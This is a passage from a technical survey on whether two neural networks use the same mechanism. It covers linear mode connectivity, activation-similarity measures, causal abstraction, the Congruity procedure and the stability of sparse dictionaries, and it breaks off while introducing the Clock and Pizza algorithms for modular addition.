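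Lubana and colleagues conjectured that if two minimizers of the loss on one dataset "cannot be linear mode connected (up to architectural symmetries)", the networks they define "must be mechanistically dissimilar". The conjecture does not imply that networks joined by a straight low-loss line share a mechanism, and Lubana and colleagues note that such a line may join dissimilar networks. Their example is a system of linear equations, y = Wx, where any weighted average of two solutions is also a solution. Suppose two inputs are always equal and the target is their common value. A network with weights (1, 0) uses only the first input, and one with weights (0, 1) uses only the second. Every network on the line between them is also correct, but resetting the first input would make the first network wrong and leave the second unaffected. The paper describes such exceptions as "primarily theoretical".

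The conjecture has been proved for a network with one hidden layer on simplified data, and experiments with fine-tuning (continuing to train a network on new data) also support it. Lubana and colleagues trained networks on pictures with cues, then fine-tuned them on pictures without cues. At small and medium learning rates, the fine-tuned network usually stayed linearly connected to the original and still relied on the cue. At a large learning rate, a barrier appeared between the two networks, and the fine-tuned one no longer relied on the cue. If the cue had predicted the class perfectly during the original training, a barrier appeared at every learning rate.

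In another experiment, 60% of the original CIFAR-10 training pictures carried a cue, and the researchers then fine-tuned the network on 2,500 clean pictures. The table compares ordinary fine-tuning at a medium learning rate with a method designed to push the network across a barrier.

| Test pictures | Ordinary fine-tuning | Pushed across a barrier |
|---|---|---|
| No cue | 75.7% | 74.1% |
| Correct cue | 98.4% | 71.5% |
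| Random cue | 23.6% | 73.4% |
| Cue kept, picture replaced (high means the network follows the cue) | 83.4% | 8.75% |

The second network ignores the cue almost completely. This fits the conjecture, but the method also uses a loss term that makes the network's average activations for each class similar on pictures with and without cues. That term directly discourages reliance on the cue, so the result can't be attributed to the barrier alone.

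### Clusters of text classifiers

Lubana and colleagues created the differences between their networks on purpose, but Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found differences among networks whose training differed only in the random seed. They all started from the same pretrained language model, BERT. The tasks were MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another), QQP (whether two questions mean the same thing) and CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical).

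For each pair of fine-tuned models, the researchers measured the largest barrier on any segment of the straight line between them, then grouped models with small barriers between them. Each task gave one large cluster and one smaller one. They compared the clusters on diagnostic test sets where shortcuts fail. One of these, HANS, has sentence pairs such as "The doctor paid the lawyer" and "The lawyer paid the doctor", which use the same words although the second sentence doesn't follow from the first.

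| Task and score | Size of smaller cluster | Ordinary test data, larger / smaller cluster | Diagnostic data, larger / smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, accuracy | 12 of 100 | 84.4% / 83.9% | 30.1% / 9.6% |
| QQP, F1 score | Not given | 0.879 / 0.872 | 0.436 / 0.424 |
| CoLA, Matthews correlation | 1 of 48 | 0.601 / 0.600 | 0.537 / 0.576 |

The two clusters of MNLI models are half a point apart on ordinary data and about 20 points apart on HANS. Juneja and colleagues interpret the models in the smaller cluster as treating a sentence as an unordered bag of words, and those in the larger cluster as using some syntax. They also found that QQP models near the middle of a cluster became more firmly part of it as training continued, so the models in the worse cluster were not simply slower to learn.

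The match between clusters and strategies is looser than the paper's title suggests. Even the better MNLI cluster scores below chance on these HANS pairs, and its models' scores vary widely, with a standard deviation of 11 points, so linearly connected models can behave quite differently. On QQP, scores on ordinary data separate the clusters better than the diagnostic scores do, and Juneja and colleagues concede that the diagnostic set may not capture the real difference. The CoLA result depends on a single unusual model. RoBERTa, a model with BERT's architecture and longer pretraining, had barriers of similar size but no clear clusters.

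Both studies considered permutations. Lubana and colleagues used activation matching in all their tests of straight lines. Juneja and colleagues applied the matching methods of Ainsworth and colleagues to the units inside each attention head and found them already aligned. A head also allows any invertible change of its queries and keys, so this search covered only a small part of the head's symmetry. But large rearrangements are unlikely because all the models started from the same pretrained weights.

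### Wide networks that connect in any order

Neither study gives much reason to infer a shared mechanism from a low-loss line, and experiments on very wide networks give a strong reason not to. Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, trained pairs of networks from different seeds and averaged their weights without matching. As the networks got wider, the averaged network's accuracy rose close to that of the originals.

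The loss did not fall as far, because the averaged network's output scores were too small. The softmax turns small scores into probabilities that are close together, even when the right class has the highest score. Ito and colleagues corrected this by multiplying all the scores by one number, which they chose using 20% of the test set. They measured the loss on the remaining 80%. The correction does not change any predicted label. The table gives the barriers at the midpoint, using corrected losses. The fully connected networks and VGG-11 were 16 times their standard width, and ResNet-20 was 32 times its standard width.

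| Network and data | Accuracy lost, no matching (points) | Loss barrier, no matching | Accuracy lost, weight matching (points) | Loss barrier, weight matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.5 | 0.013 | −0.03 | −0.003 |
| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | 2.5 | 0.056 | 4.9 | 0.155 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 1.3 | 0.066 | 7.0 | 0.177 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 2.7 | 0.087 | 5.1 | 0.173 |

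The results varied a lot between pairs, but in three of the four settings the average barrier was higher with matching than without it. Ito and colleagues also shuffled the units at random before averaging, and the merged networks still had high accuracy. A random shuffle destroys any correspondence between units in the same position, so the high accuracy cannot be due to corresponding units lining up.

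The explanation is that the averaged network contains both originals and acts as an ensemble, a group of networks whose outputs one combines. Write f_ℓ(x; θ) for the activations of layer ℓ. At a point λθ_A + (1 − λ)θ_B on the line, Ito and colleagues propose that

f_ℓ(x; λθ_A + (1 − λ)θ_B) = λ^ℓ f_ℓ(x; θ_A) + (1 − λ)^ℓ f_ℓ(x; θ_B).

They call this layerwise exponentially weighted connectivity, and they proved that it holds for networks without biases under two conditions. First, the ReLU must act like a linear function on mixtures of the two networks' totals. This happens, for instance, if no unit is strongly active in both. Second, each network's weights must give zero when applied to the other's activations (reciprocal orthogonality).

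The proof goes layer by layer. The merged layer multiplies mixed weights by mixed activations, which gives four products. The second condition eliminates the two that combine one network's weights with the other's activations. The remaining two each gain another factor of λ or 1 − λ, and the first condition lets the ReLU be applied to each separately.

In a network with four layers of weights, each original network's scores are therefore multiplied by 1/16 at the midpoint, so the merged scores are too small but favour the same class as the sum of the original scores. At λ = 0.6, the factors are 0.6⁴ ≈ 0.130 and 0.4⁴ ≈ 0.026, so the first network's factor is about 84% of their total.

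The measurements fit this account. At the last layer, the merged scores pointed in almost exactly the same direction as the sum of the originals' scores. Most units in the very wide networks were barely active, and the strongly active ones in the two networks overlapped less as width increased. When Ito and colleagues reduced the penalty on large weights from 0.003 to 0.0001, both conditions failed in VGG-11 and ResNet-20 and large barriers appeared.

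Ito and colleagues moved a trained network in a random direction by the distance between two trained networks, and at large widths its accuracy hardly changed. They argue that this tolerance of random changes does not explain their result, because a random step barely alters the hidden activations, whereas two trained networks have different activations, and because tolerance would not make the scores shrink with depth. Still, if a random step of that length hardly affects accuracy, low loss along a line of the same length is weak evidence about the network at the other end.

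### Two algorithms in one hidden layer

The ensemble explanation is easiest to see in a network with one hidden layer and no biases. Suppose network A uses only the first half of the hidden units and network B only the second half, with all other weights zero. A unit in the first half has incoming weights w and outgoing weight a in A, and zeros in B. At the midpoint, these weights become w/2 and a/2, so the unit contributes

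(a/2)·ReLU(w·x/2) = ¼·a·ReLU(w·x).

The same holds for B's units, and the averaged network computes (A(x) + B(x))/4. At a fraction t of the way from A to B, the network computes (1 − t)²A(x) + t²B(x). If A and B are classifiers that both give the right class the highest score, so does every network on the line, regardless of how A and B compute their scores.

It therefore applies to the two networks for |x| that may or may not be different algorithms, g(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) and h(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 10) + 10. A second input that always equals 1 can replace the biases in both networks. The constant 10 in h then becomes 10·ReLU(1), so h needs three hidden units and g needs two. If the two networks occupy separate units in a layer of five, the midpoint of their weights gives a network that outputs |x|/2 for every x ≥ −10, and doubling that output gives |x| exactly.

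Removing single units from the midpoint network shows that it still contains both computations. At x = 3 the midpoint outputs 1.5. Removing g's ReLU(x) unit leaves 0.75, because the part that came from g now contributes 0. Removing h's ReLU(x) unit leaves 0, because the part that came from h now contributes −0.75, which cancels the 0.75 from g. Moving along the line shrinks one network's contribution and increases the other's, without turning one way of computing |x| into the other.

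### Linearity in every layer

Loss is a single number, so perhaps a test that examines every layer would do better. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity*, proposed such a test, called layerwise linear feature connectivity. It requires that, for every layer ℓ and every α between 0 and 1, some positive number c makes

c·f_ℓ(αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B) = α·f_ℓ(θ_A) + (1 − α)·f_ℓ(θ_B)

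hold on the data. Up to scale, the merged network's activations must be the same mixture of the originals' activations as its weights are of their weights.

This is a much stronger requirement than low loss. If each original misclassifies at most a fraction ε of the inputs, the property guarantees that every network on the line misclassifies at most 2ε, because the mixed scores are right whenever both originals are. Zhou and colleagues found that the property held closely in nearly all layers whenever two networks were linearly connected. They obtained connected pairs by matching, and by training one network for a few epochs, then training two copies of it with different data orders. The result was not automatic, because the two originals' activations did not already point in the same direction.

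But g and h pass this test exactly. In the five-unit layer, the activations at any point on the line are the required mixture, with c = 1. For x ≥ −10, the output is |x| multiplied by α² + (1 − α)², so the equation holds when c is the inverse of that factor. Two networks can therefore have this property without sharing an algorithm or even a single active unit.

The two cases are easier to tell apart in deeper networks. The midpoint doesn't help, because an ensemble always gives an equal mixture there. At α = 1/4, the definition requires a mixture of 1 to 3 in every layer, whereas an ensemble gives 1 to 27 in the third layer. But Zhou and colleagues measured agreement by cosine, and if the two networks' activations are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between those mixtures is about 0.96. A shortfall of 0.04 is easy to overlook.

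A better way to distinguish the cases comes from the conditions that Zhou and colleagues identified as the cause of the property. One is the same condition on the ReLU as before. The other, commutativity, is

W_A z_A + W_B z_B = W_A z_B + W_B z_A,

where W_A and W_B are the two networks' weights in a layer and z_A and z_B are the activations that enter it. If the networks exchange activations, the sum of their results must stay the same. When A and B use separate halves of a layer, the left side is A(x) + B(x) and the right side is zero, so commutativity fails. In the unmatched wide networks, Ito and colleagues found that it failed badly in every layer except the first, which receives the same input in both networks. They point out that commutativity tends to hold when the two networks' weights are close, while the ensemble explanation needs them to be very different.

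Commutativity is much closer to a test of shared mechanism than the loss is, because it depends on whether one network's layer can use the other's activations. But it concerns only the sum of the two exchanges, so a mistake in one can cancel a mistake in the other. It also holds automatically in any layer where both networks have the same weights, however different their activations are.

### When no line turns up

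The converse rule also has problems. In the experiments described earlier, matching left large barriers between ResNets of ordinary width but removed them between very wide ones. By the converse rule, different seeds would give different mechanisms in the narrower networks and a shared one in the wide networks. That is possible, but correcting the reduced variance of averaged units also lowers the barrier without changing either network, so the barrier's height does not measure how much their mechanisms differ.

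A failed search is weak evidence too, because a different search may succeed. *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai, 2026) looked for permutations that stop two networks from interfering with each other, instead of permutations that make them alike. The table gives the accuracy of VGG-11 networks and of their averages, for a search that used only the weights.

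| Network | CIFAR-10, standard width | CIFAR-100, twice standard width |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 86.7% | 65.6% |
| Average, no matching | 60.9% | 37.9% |
| Average, weight matching | 80.4% | 54.2% |
| Average, search for low interference | 87.1% | 65.0% |

Neither the failure of weight matching nor the success of the permutation that closed the gap shows whether the networks share a mechanism. The permutation works by keeping the two computations apart. The same method merged a network trained on handwritten digits with one trained on pictures of clothing, by adding their weights instead of averaging them. The merged network's scores had a cosine above 0.99 with the sum of the original networks' scores. This is not a case of linear mode connectivity, because the two networks do different tasks, but it shows that merging can succeed when there is hardly any mechanism to share.

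Two networks can share a mechanism even when no permutation aligns them. For example, two networks might each carry x unchanged, along with a running total that starts at 0. Each network has two blocks, and each block has one hidden unit that reads x and adds its activation to the total.

| | First block adds | Second block adds | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network C | ReLU(x) | ReLU(−x) | \|x\| |
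| Network D | ReLU(−x) | ReLU(x) | \|x\| |
| Average of C and D | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In each block, the incoming weight is 1 in one network and −1 in the other, so the average is 0. Each block has only one unit, so there are no units to reorder. Positive rescaling does not help, because the first block's incoming weight still passes through zero somewhere on the line, and at that point the one remaining unit cannot produce |x|. Yet C and D use the same two units, and silencing either unit has the same effect on both networks' outputs. They differ only in the order of two additions, which few people would call a difference in algorithm.

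C and D are also a counterexample to the conjecture of Lubana and colleagues, at least if the only symmetries allowed are permutations and rescalings. The two networks compute the same function, so they have the same invariances, but no low-loss line joins them. Another counterexample is the pair of networks that Ainsworth and colleagues built by hand, which test two coordinates in opposite orders. The conjecture is mainly about the solutions that SGD finds, and it may still hold for those. The experiments with planted cues do not show how often training puts the same feature in different layers. A similar difficulty arises for networks trained on modular addition, whose circuits can differ only in frequency.

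### What to measure besides the loss

A low-loss line shows that averaging two networks' weights gives a network that still does the task. That network could be an ensemble that runs the two original computations side by side, so a researcher has to rule this out before using the line as evidence of a shared mechanism. One sign of an ensemble is that the merged network's activations at the midpoint shrink by a further factor of two in each layer, although normalization can hide this. A more direct check is to feed one network's activations into the other's next layer. If the result is close to zero, the merged network is an ensemble. If the next layer responds much as it does to its own network's activations, the two networks represent information similarly at that point, but this check, rather than the line, is the evidence for that.

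A barrier that remains after careful matching is more useful as a reason to run further tests than as proof that two networks use different mechanisms. Barriers did indicate differences in behaviour among the classifiers with planted cues and the BERT models fine-tuned on MNLI, and tests on altered or diagnostic inputs showed what those differences were.

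## How to tell whether two networks run the same algorithm

Comparing what happens inside the two networks is a more direct test than looking for a low-loss line between them. Researchers either measure how similar the networks' activations are, or change parts of the networks and check whether the effects match those expected from a candidate algorithm. Either way, they must decide which differences to ignore, and that decision can determine whether the networks count as running the same algorithm.

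### Comparing activations

To compare a layer of one network with a layer of another, a researcher runs the same inputs through both networks and records each layer's activations in a table, with a row for each input and a column for each unit. The columns of the two tables rarely match, so a measure of similarity has to allow for some changes to the tables. The common measures differ mainly in which changes they allow.

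Unit matching pairs the units one to one and averages the correlations within the pairs, so the result doesn't depend on the units' order or scale. Procrustes distance measures how far apart the two networks' activations remain after rotating or reflecting one set to fit the other as closely as possible. Linear regression predicts each unit in one network from a weighted sum of the units in the other, and invertible linear changes don't affect the result.

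Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Simon Kornblith and colleagues proposed in 2019, compares the inputs instead of the units. Two networks score highly if they treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. If X and Y are the two tables after subtracting each column's average, the linear version is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Rotating either table or multiplying all of it by one number leaves this score unchanged.

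For example, suppose three networks each have a layer of two units. The table gives their activations on four inputs, with each unit's average subtracted.

| Input | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 0 | 3, 4 | 5, 0 |
| 2 | −5, 0 | −3, −4 | −5, 0 |
| 3 | 0, 5 | −4, 3 | 0, 20 |
| 4 | 0, −5 | 4, −3 | 0, −20 |

Rotating A's activations by about 53 degrees, which turns (a₁, a₂) into (0.6a₁ − 0.8a₂, 0.8a₁ + 0.6a₂), gives B's exactly. No reordering of the units does this, since the squared differences between A and B add up to 80 with B's units in their original order and to 200 with them swapped. C is A with its second unit multiplied by 4.

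The next table gives scores for these pairs and for the hidden layers of the two networks for |x|, g(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) and h(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 10) + 10, for inputs spread evenly from −10 to 10. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

| Measure | Changes it ignores | A and B | A and C | g and h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit matching (average correlation) | Reordering, positive rescaling of each unit | 0.60 | 1 | 0.15 |
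| Procrustes (cosine after the best rotation) | Rotation, reflection, overall size | 1 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| CKA | Rotation, reflection, overall size | 1 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| Linear regression (variance explained) | Any invertible linear change | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Linear regression gives g and h a perfect score because ReLU(x + 10) equals ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) + 10 throughout this range, so one can compute h's activations exactly from g's. Unit matching gives them a score of 0.15 because h has no unit that behaves like ReLU(−x). If someone uses one of these scores to decide whether g and h run the same algorithm, their choice of measure largely determines the answer.

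A sensible choice is to ignore changes that are weight symmetries of the layer being compared. For ReLU units, these are reorderings and positive rescalings, so unit matching is appropriate. For these units, CKA wrongly lowers C's score because of a rescaling, which is trivial, and wrongly gives B a perfect score despite a rotation, which is generally not a symmetry of a ReLU layer. In a residual stream with RMSNorm, rotation is a symmetry, so Procrustes distance is a better choice. Inside an attention head, linear regression is reasonable because any invertible change to the queries can be cancelled in the keys.

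Unlike these scores, stitching takes account of how later layers use the activations. The researcher connects the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small added layer, usually a linear one, and trains only that layer. If the hybrid does the task about as well as the originals, the later layers can use what the other network's early layers produce. The test ignores differences that the connecting layer can undo or that the later layers don't use. It can't distinguish g from h, because a linear connecting layer with a bias can convert g's activations into h's exactly. The connecting layer may also do some of the task itself, since it is trained only to make the outputs correct.

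### Checking an algorithm by intervention

Causal abstraction is a stricter standard. It requires a candidate algorithm and a map that assigns parts of the network to the algorithm's variables. The network realizes the algorithm if changing those parts always has the effect that the algorithm predicts. A common test uses interchange interventions:

1. Choose two inputs and one variable in the algorithm.
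2. Run the algorithm on the first input, but give the variable the value it has on the second.
3. Run the network on the first input, but give the units assigned to that variable the activations they have on the second.
4. Compare the two outputs.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the outputs agree. Agreement on ordinary inputs doesn't guarantee a high score, because most interventions put the network in a state that no single input produces.

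The case-splitting algorithm for |x| computes P = max(x, 0) and N = max(−x, 0) and outputs P + N. The sign-flipping algorithm computes S = −x and P = max(x, 0) and outputs S + 2P. Suppose we assign P to the ReLU(x) unit in h, run h on x = 3, and replace that unit's activation with its value at x = 5. The network outputs 2·5 − 13 + 10 = 7. The sign-flipping algorithm also gives −3 + 2·5 = 7, but the case-splitting algorithm gives 5 + 0 = 5, so h fails the test for case-splitting under this map.

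Researchers often let a variable correspond to a combination of units, because networks can spread one quantity over several units. In h, we can define N as ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 10) + 10. To change P from 3 to 5 while keeping N at 0, we then change the two units' activations from 3 and 13 to 5 and 15. The network outputs 10 − 15 + 10 = 5, as the case-splitting algorithm predicts. The prediction holds for every pair of inputs of at least −10, because 2P − (P − N + 10) + 10 = P + N. So h realizes both the case-splitting and sign-flipping algorithms if variables can be linear combinations of units, but only the sign-flipping algorithm if each variable has to be a single unit.

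Sun and Toneva prove that some restriction of this kind is unavoidable. If researchers may choose any level of description after the fact, any two networks that compute the same function on a task count as equivalent. Their proof gives several ways to make them so:

- Describe each network as a single step from input to output. The two descriptions are then identical.
- Build a larger network that runs both originals side by side and averages their outputs. Each original is then an abstraction of the same network.
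- If each network has a part that never affects the output, use that part to store a coded copy of the other network's hidden state. This is possible in principle because a single real number can encode any finite list of real numbers.

So "same algorithm" means no more than "same function" until someone fixes the level of description and the permitted maps.

Even with a fixed map, an intervention can mislead. As Méloux and colleagues recount, Aleksandar Makelov and others warned in 2023 that interventions can activate pathways that are dormant on ordinary inputs, in which case the explanation misrepresents how the network normally works. Zhengxuan Wu and others replied that such an explanation still lets people predict and control the network. That may be enough for an engineer who wants to change the network's behaviour, but not for someone trying to tell whether two networks run the same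 algorithm.

### Comparing algorithms without naming them

Causal abstraction requires a candidate algorithm, and for most tasks nobody has a complete list of candidates. Sun and Toneva therefore ask whether two networks share an algorithm without identifying it. They call an algorithm at a fixed level of description an "interpretation", and any set of weights that realizes it under the permitted maps an "implementation". Two interpretations are equivalent if every implementation of one is also an implementation of the other.

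The definition compares sets of networks because one network can realize several algorithms. The two networks for |x| both realize the case-splitting algorithm if linear combinations are allowed, but sharing that algorithm would not make all the other algorithms they realize equivalent. To allow for sets that nearly match, Sun and Toneva measure the distance from each network in either set to the nearest network in the other, and call two interpretations approximately equivalent if the largest of these distances is small.

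Nobody can list every implementation, so their procedure, Congruity, uses a sample:

1. For each of the two networks, find components that do not matter for the task.
2. Alter some of these components to produce variants. A variant should still run the same algorithm, because the parts that do the task have not changed.
3. Draw two variants from each network. Score 1 if the first network's variants are at least as close to each other as one of them is to a variant of the second network, and 0 otherwise.
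4. Make the same comparison starting from the second network, and add the two scores.
5. Repeat this many times. If the average total is s, the congruity is 1 − |s − 1|.

If the two sets of variants are indistinguishable, each comparison is like a coin toss, so s is about 1 and congruity is close to 1. If every variant is closer to its own set, s is 2 and congruity is 0. If variants are closer to their own set in 70% of comparisons in each direction, s is 1.4 and congruity is 0.6.

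The formula can give a high score to two sets that do not overlap. Suppose one algorithm's implementations lie close together at the centre of a sphere, and the other's are scattered over its surface. Implementations at the centre are always closer to each other than to those on the surface, which scores 1. In a space of many dimensions, two random points on the surface are usually about 1.41 times the radius apart, so they are farther from each other than from the centre, which scores 0. The two scores add up to 1, which gives a congruity of 1.

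The procedure also depends on a measure of distance. Sun and Toneva use linear regression in both directions and take the worse result. Their formal definition, however, excludes linear maps that lengthen any vector, and two such restricted maps can undo each other only if both preserve length. Networks A and C above would therefore count as different under that definition, although ordinary linear regression gives them a perfect score.

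### Sorting, counting and finding the right name

Sun and Toneva tested Congruity on their six hand-coded ways of checking that a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of them sort the list first and differ in what they check next. One checks whether neighbouring numbers all differ by the same amount, and another whether odd and even numbers alternate. The other two use counting. One of these replaces each number with a count of the smaller numbers in the list, then checks whether any count appears twice.

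They wrote the solutions in RASP, a programming language whose programs can be compiled into transformers. They trained the 100 variants of each solution to respond to interventions in the same way as that solution's compiled transformer. The variants had two to six layers, two to eight attention heads per layer and between 32 and 2,048 numbers per token, so similar architecture alone could not account for high scores.

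Networks with the same solution had high congruity. The average was 0.43 within the group of four sorting solutions and 0.01 between sorting and counting solutions. The 0.43 may include each solution's comparison with itself. If it does, and those scores are close to 1, different sorting solutions average about 0.24, still far above 0.01. Congruity therefore seems to vary with how similar two solutions are, at least among networks built to follow known algorithms. Whether the four sorting solutions count as one algorithm or four depends on whether the description of the algorithm includes the final check.

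A second test used language models that were not built to follow a given algorithm. The task was indirect-object identification, in which a model has to complete a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary". Earlier studies had found that the small and medium versions of GPT-2 use the same circuit for this task, and that the Pythia models, a family trained at many sizes, share a different one. Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each model by replacing the outputs of attention heads outside its circuit with the outputs those heads produce when the two names are swapped. They compared activations on 200 sentences.

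Average congruity was 0.13 between the GPT-2 and Pythia families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. This agrees with the earlier studies, and scores within families are high even between models of very different sizes. The low score between families is harder to interpret, because the two families also differ in their training text and in how they encode a token's position. However, Pythia-160M was unusually congruent with GPT-2 medium, and Pythia-410M with GPT-2 small, for reasons Sun and Toneva could not establish.

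Scores from different experiments are not directly comparable. In a third experiment, Sun and Toneva compared how GPT-2 identifies parts of speech with how it predicts the next token in ordinary text. Congruity was 0.48 over all tokens, slightly higher than the average among the sorting solutions. It was clearly higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, whose prediction they had expected to depend mostly on grammar. The 0.48 is a useful baseline within that experiment, but it doesn't mean that predicting text is as similar to identifying parts of speech as one sorting solution is to another.

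The theory gives the procedure less support than the experiments do. Sun and Toneva prove that similar activations imply similar interpretations, but the guarantee weakens as the implementations of each interpretation become more varied, so it says little about coarsely described algorithms. They also give a lower bound on the distance ε between two interpretations:

ε ≥ (d − (δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ)) / (L + 1).

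Here d is the distance between the networks' activations, Δ limits the difference between their outputs, and δ₁ and δ₂ limit how far each network's hidden layers are from being linear recodings of its output. L measures how sensitive the activations are to changes in the circuit. The bound is meant to show that very different activations imply different algorithms, but it rules nothing out. A lemma in the same paper proves, under the same assumptions, that d is at most δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ, so the right-hand side is never positive.

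### One network, many explanations

Congruity avoids naming an algorithm partly because a single network can have many valid explanations. Méloux and colleagues found more than one algorithm in an XOR network with two hidden layers of three units each, which is small enough for a nearly exhaustive search.

Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits by running every subset of the network's units and connections that links the inputs to the output as if it were a complete network. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to read each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. A reading was valid if some division of the unit's activations into 0s and 1s matched what the gate should output, given the readings of the units before it. Each circuit had 535.8 valid readings on average, or 45,543 in total, not counting readings that differ only by swapping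 0 and 1.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate formulas for XOR and looking for units that could carry out the intermediate steps. They found 159 ways to map the formulas onto the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including at least one for each formula.

These totals overstate the number of algorithms, because the same formula placed in different units counts as a separate explanation. But the results for the two formulas show that the explanations differ in more than location. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one circuit reading.

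Méloux and colleagues found that training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. This is some reason to expect fewer explanations per task in networks that have to use their units efficiently. However, when they trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the options to one in their experiments. They also question whether an explanation should be rejected because it uses one more unit than an entirely different one.

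Finding one algorithm in the first network and another in the second does not show that the networks differ, because each might pass the test for both algorithms. The researcher has to test both algorithms on both networks, with the same permitted maps. If one network passes the test for an algorithm and the other fails it under every permitted map, the networks differ at that level of description. Few experiments go this far, and the need for these tests is one reason researchers still disagree about which algorithms networks use for modular addition.

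### Differences that come from the tool

The method of analysis can also produce differences when there is only one network. Many researchers describe a network's activations with a sparse dictionary, a long list of directions learned so that a few of them add up to approximate the activations on any input. They treat each direction as a feature, such as "mentions tennis". Training a dictionary depends on a random seed, so two runs on the same network can give different features.

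In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. Their method, VPD, divides each weight matrix into pieces that each read one direction in the input and write to one direction in the output. Only a small share of the pieces should matter for any one input. They compared VPD with transcoders, which imitate a network's feed-forward layers using a sparse dictionary.

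They ran each method twice on the same model with different seeds. For each direction or piece from one run, they found the most similar one from the other run and recorded the cosine similarity between them. The table gives the averages, where 1 would mean every direction or piece had an exact match.

| Method | Average best match between two seeds |
|---|---|
| Transcoder, trained to imitate each layer | 0.81 |
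| Cross-layer transcoder, trained to imitate each layer | 0.61 |
| Transcoder, trained on the model's final output | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, trained on the model's final output | 0.35 |
| VPD, read directions | 0.52 |
| VPD, write directions | 0.48 |
| VPD, whole pieces | 0.28 |

For VPD before any training, the scores are about 0.13 for directions and 0.01 for whole pieces, so the two runs agree much more than chance would predict. The score for whole pieces is lower partly because the cosine between two pieces is the product of the cosines of their read and write directions, and 0.52 × 0.48 is only about 0.25.

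Agreement between seeds does not show that a method has found the network's real mechanisms. Transcoders trained to imitate each layer agree most across seeds, but 57% of the features in a small transcoder have more than one match in one eight times larger, compared with 2.7% of VPD's pieces for a similar increase. Bushnaq and colleagues also doubt that there is a single correct decomposition. A network may have a range of equally good ones, so the decompositions from two seeds can differ without either being wrong.

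Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more optimistic in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They accept that dictionaries vary with the seed, but argue that a model's activations are built from a fixed set of "atomic" features and that any one dictionary captures only some of them. They prove that the best exact dictionary is unique up to the order of its entries if each input uses few features and the features occur in enough combinations. A dictionary that is too small should capture the most common features first, so larger dictionaries should include most of the features in smaller ones.

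Peng and colleagues tested feature dictionaries on two models that turn text into lists of numbers. About 70% of the features in dictionaries with roughly 4,000 entries had matches in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 entries. Pairs of dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their features. With principal component analysis, an older method of finding important directions, the overlap was mostly 0% and never more than 15%. They also found that some broad features split into narrower ones as the dictionary grew, then reappeared in a still larger dictionary.

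These results suggest that some of the variation comes from dictionaries that are too small or trained on different text. But about 30% of the features in the smaller dictionaries lacked a match in at least one larger one, so the results don't establish that every feature is stable. The model stayed the same in either case, so none of this variation is a difference between networks.

Before comparing two networks with such a tool, a researcher should therefore run it twice on each one. If two runs on the same network get an agreement score of 0.48, a score of 0.45 between the two networks is little evidence that they differ.

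## Modular addition: one algorithm or several?

Researchers have analyzed networks trained on modular addition more thoroughly than those trained on almost any other task, yet they still disagree about how many algorithms these networks use. Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock, where three hours after 10 is 1. In most of the disputed experiments, the network receives two whole numbers, a and b, each from 0 to 58, and must output the remainder when a + b is divided by 59. For example, 40 + 30 is 70, so the answer is 11.

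The task has only 3,481 possible questions. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained small transformers on 80% of them. Most of the trained networks answered all of the other 20% correctly, so they had not simply memorized the training answers. Zhong and colleagues concluded that there were at least two algorithms for the task, and that a small change of architecture largely determined which one a network learned. In 2025, overlapping groups of researchers replied in two papers that there is only one.

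### Numbers on a circle

The network first converts each input number into an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. In many trained networks, the embeddings form several circles. On a circle of frequency k, the number a has the position

E_a = (cos(wa), sin(wa)), where w = 2πk/59.

With k = 1, the numbers run around the circle in their usual order, 6.1° apart. With k = 17, the numbers 0 and 1 are 17 positions apart, and numbers that differ by 7 are neighbours, because 17 × 7 = 119, which is 1 more than 2 × 59.

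Circles suit this task because angles wrap around, as sums do in modular addition. If a network adds the angles of a and b, it gets the angle of the correct answer without a separate step for the remainder. The network outputs a score, or logit, for each of the 59 possible answers, and its answer is the one with the highest logit.

### The Clock

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer adds angles, and Zhong and colleagues named the procedure the Clock. It has three steps:

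1. Place a and b on the circle.
2. Add their angles, using the identities cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. For each possible answer c, multiply the coordinates of the result by those of c and add the products.

The logit for c is then

Q_clock = cos(w(a + b − c)),

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer. The second step multiplies coordinates of a by coordinates of b. Attention can do this, because it multiplies what a token passes on by a share that itself depends on the tokens.

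### The Pizza

Zhong and colleagues also trained transformers with constant attention, in which every token takes the same amount from every other token. This kind of attention can add embeddings but not multiply them. They found that these networks use a different procedure, the Pizza:

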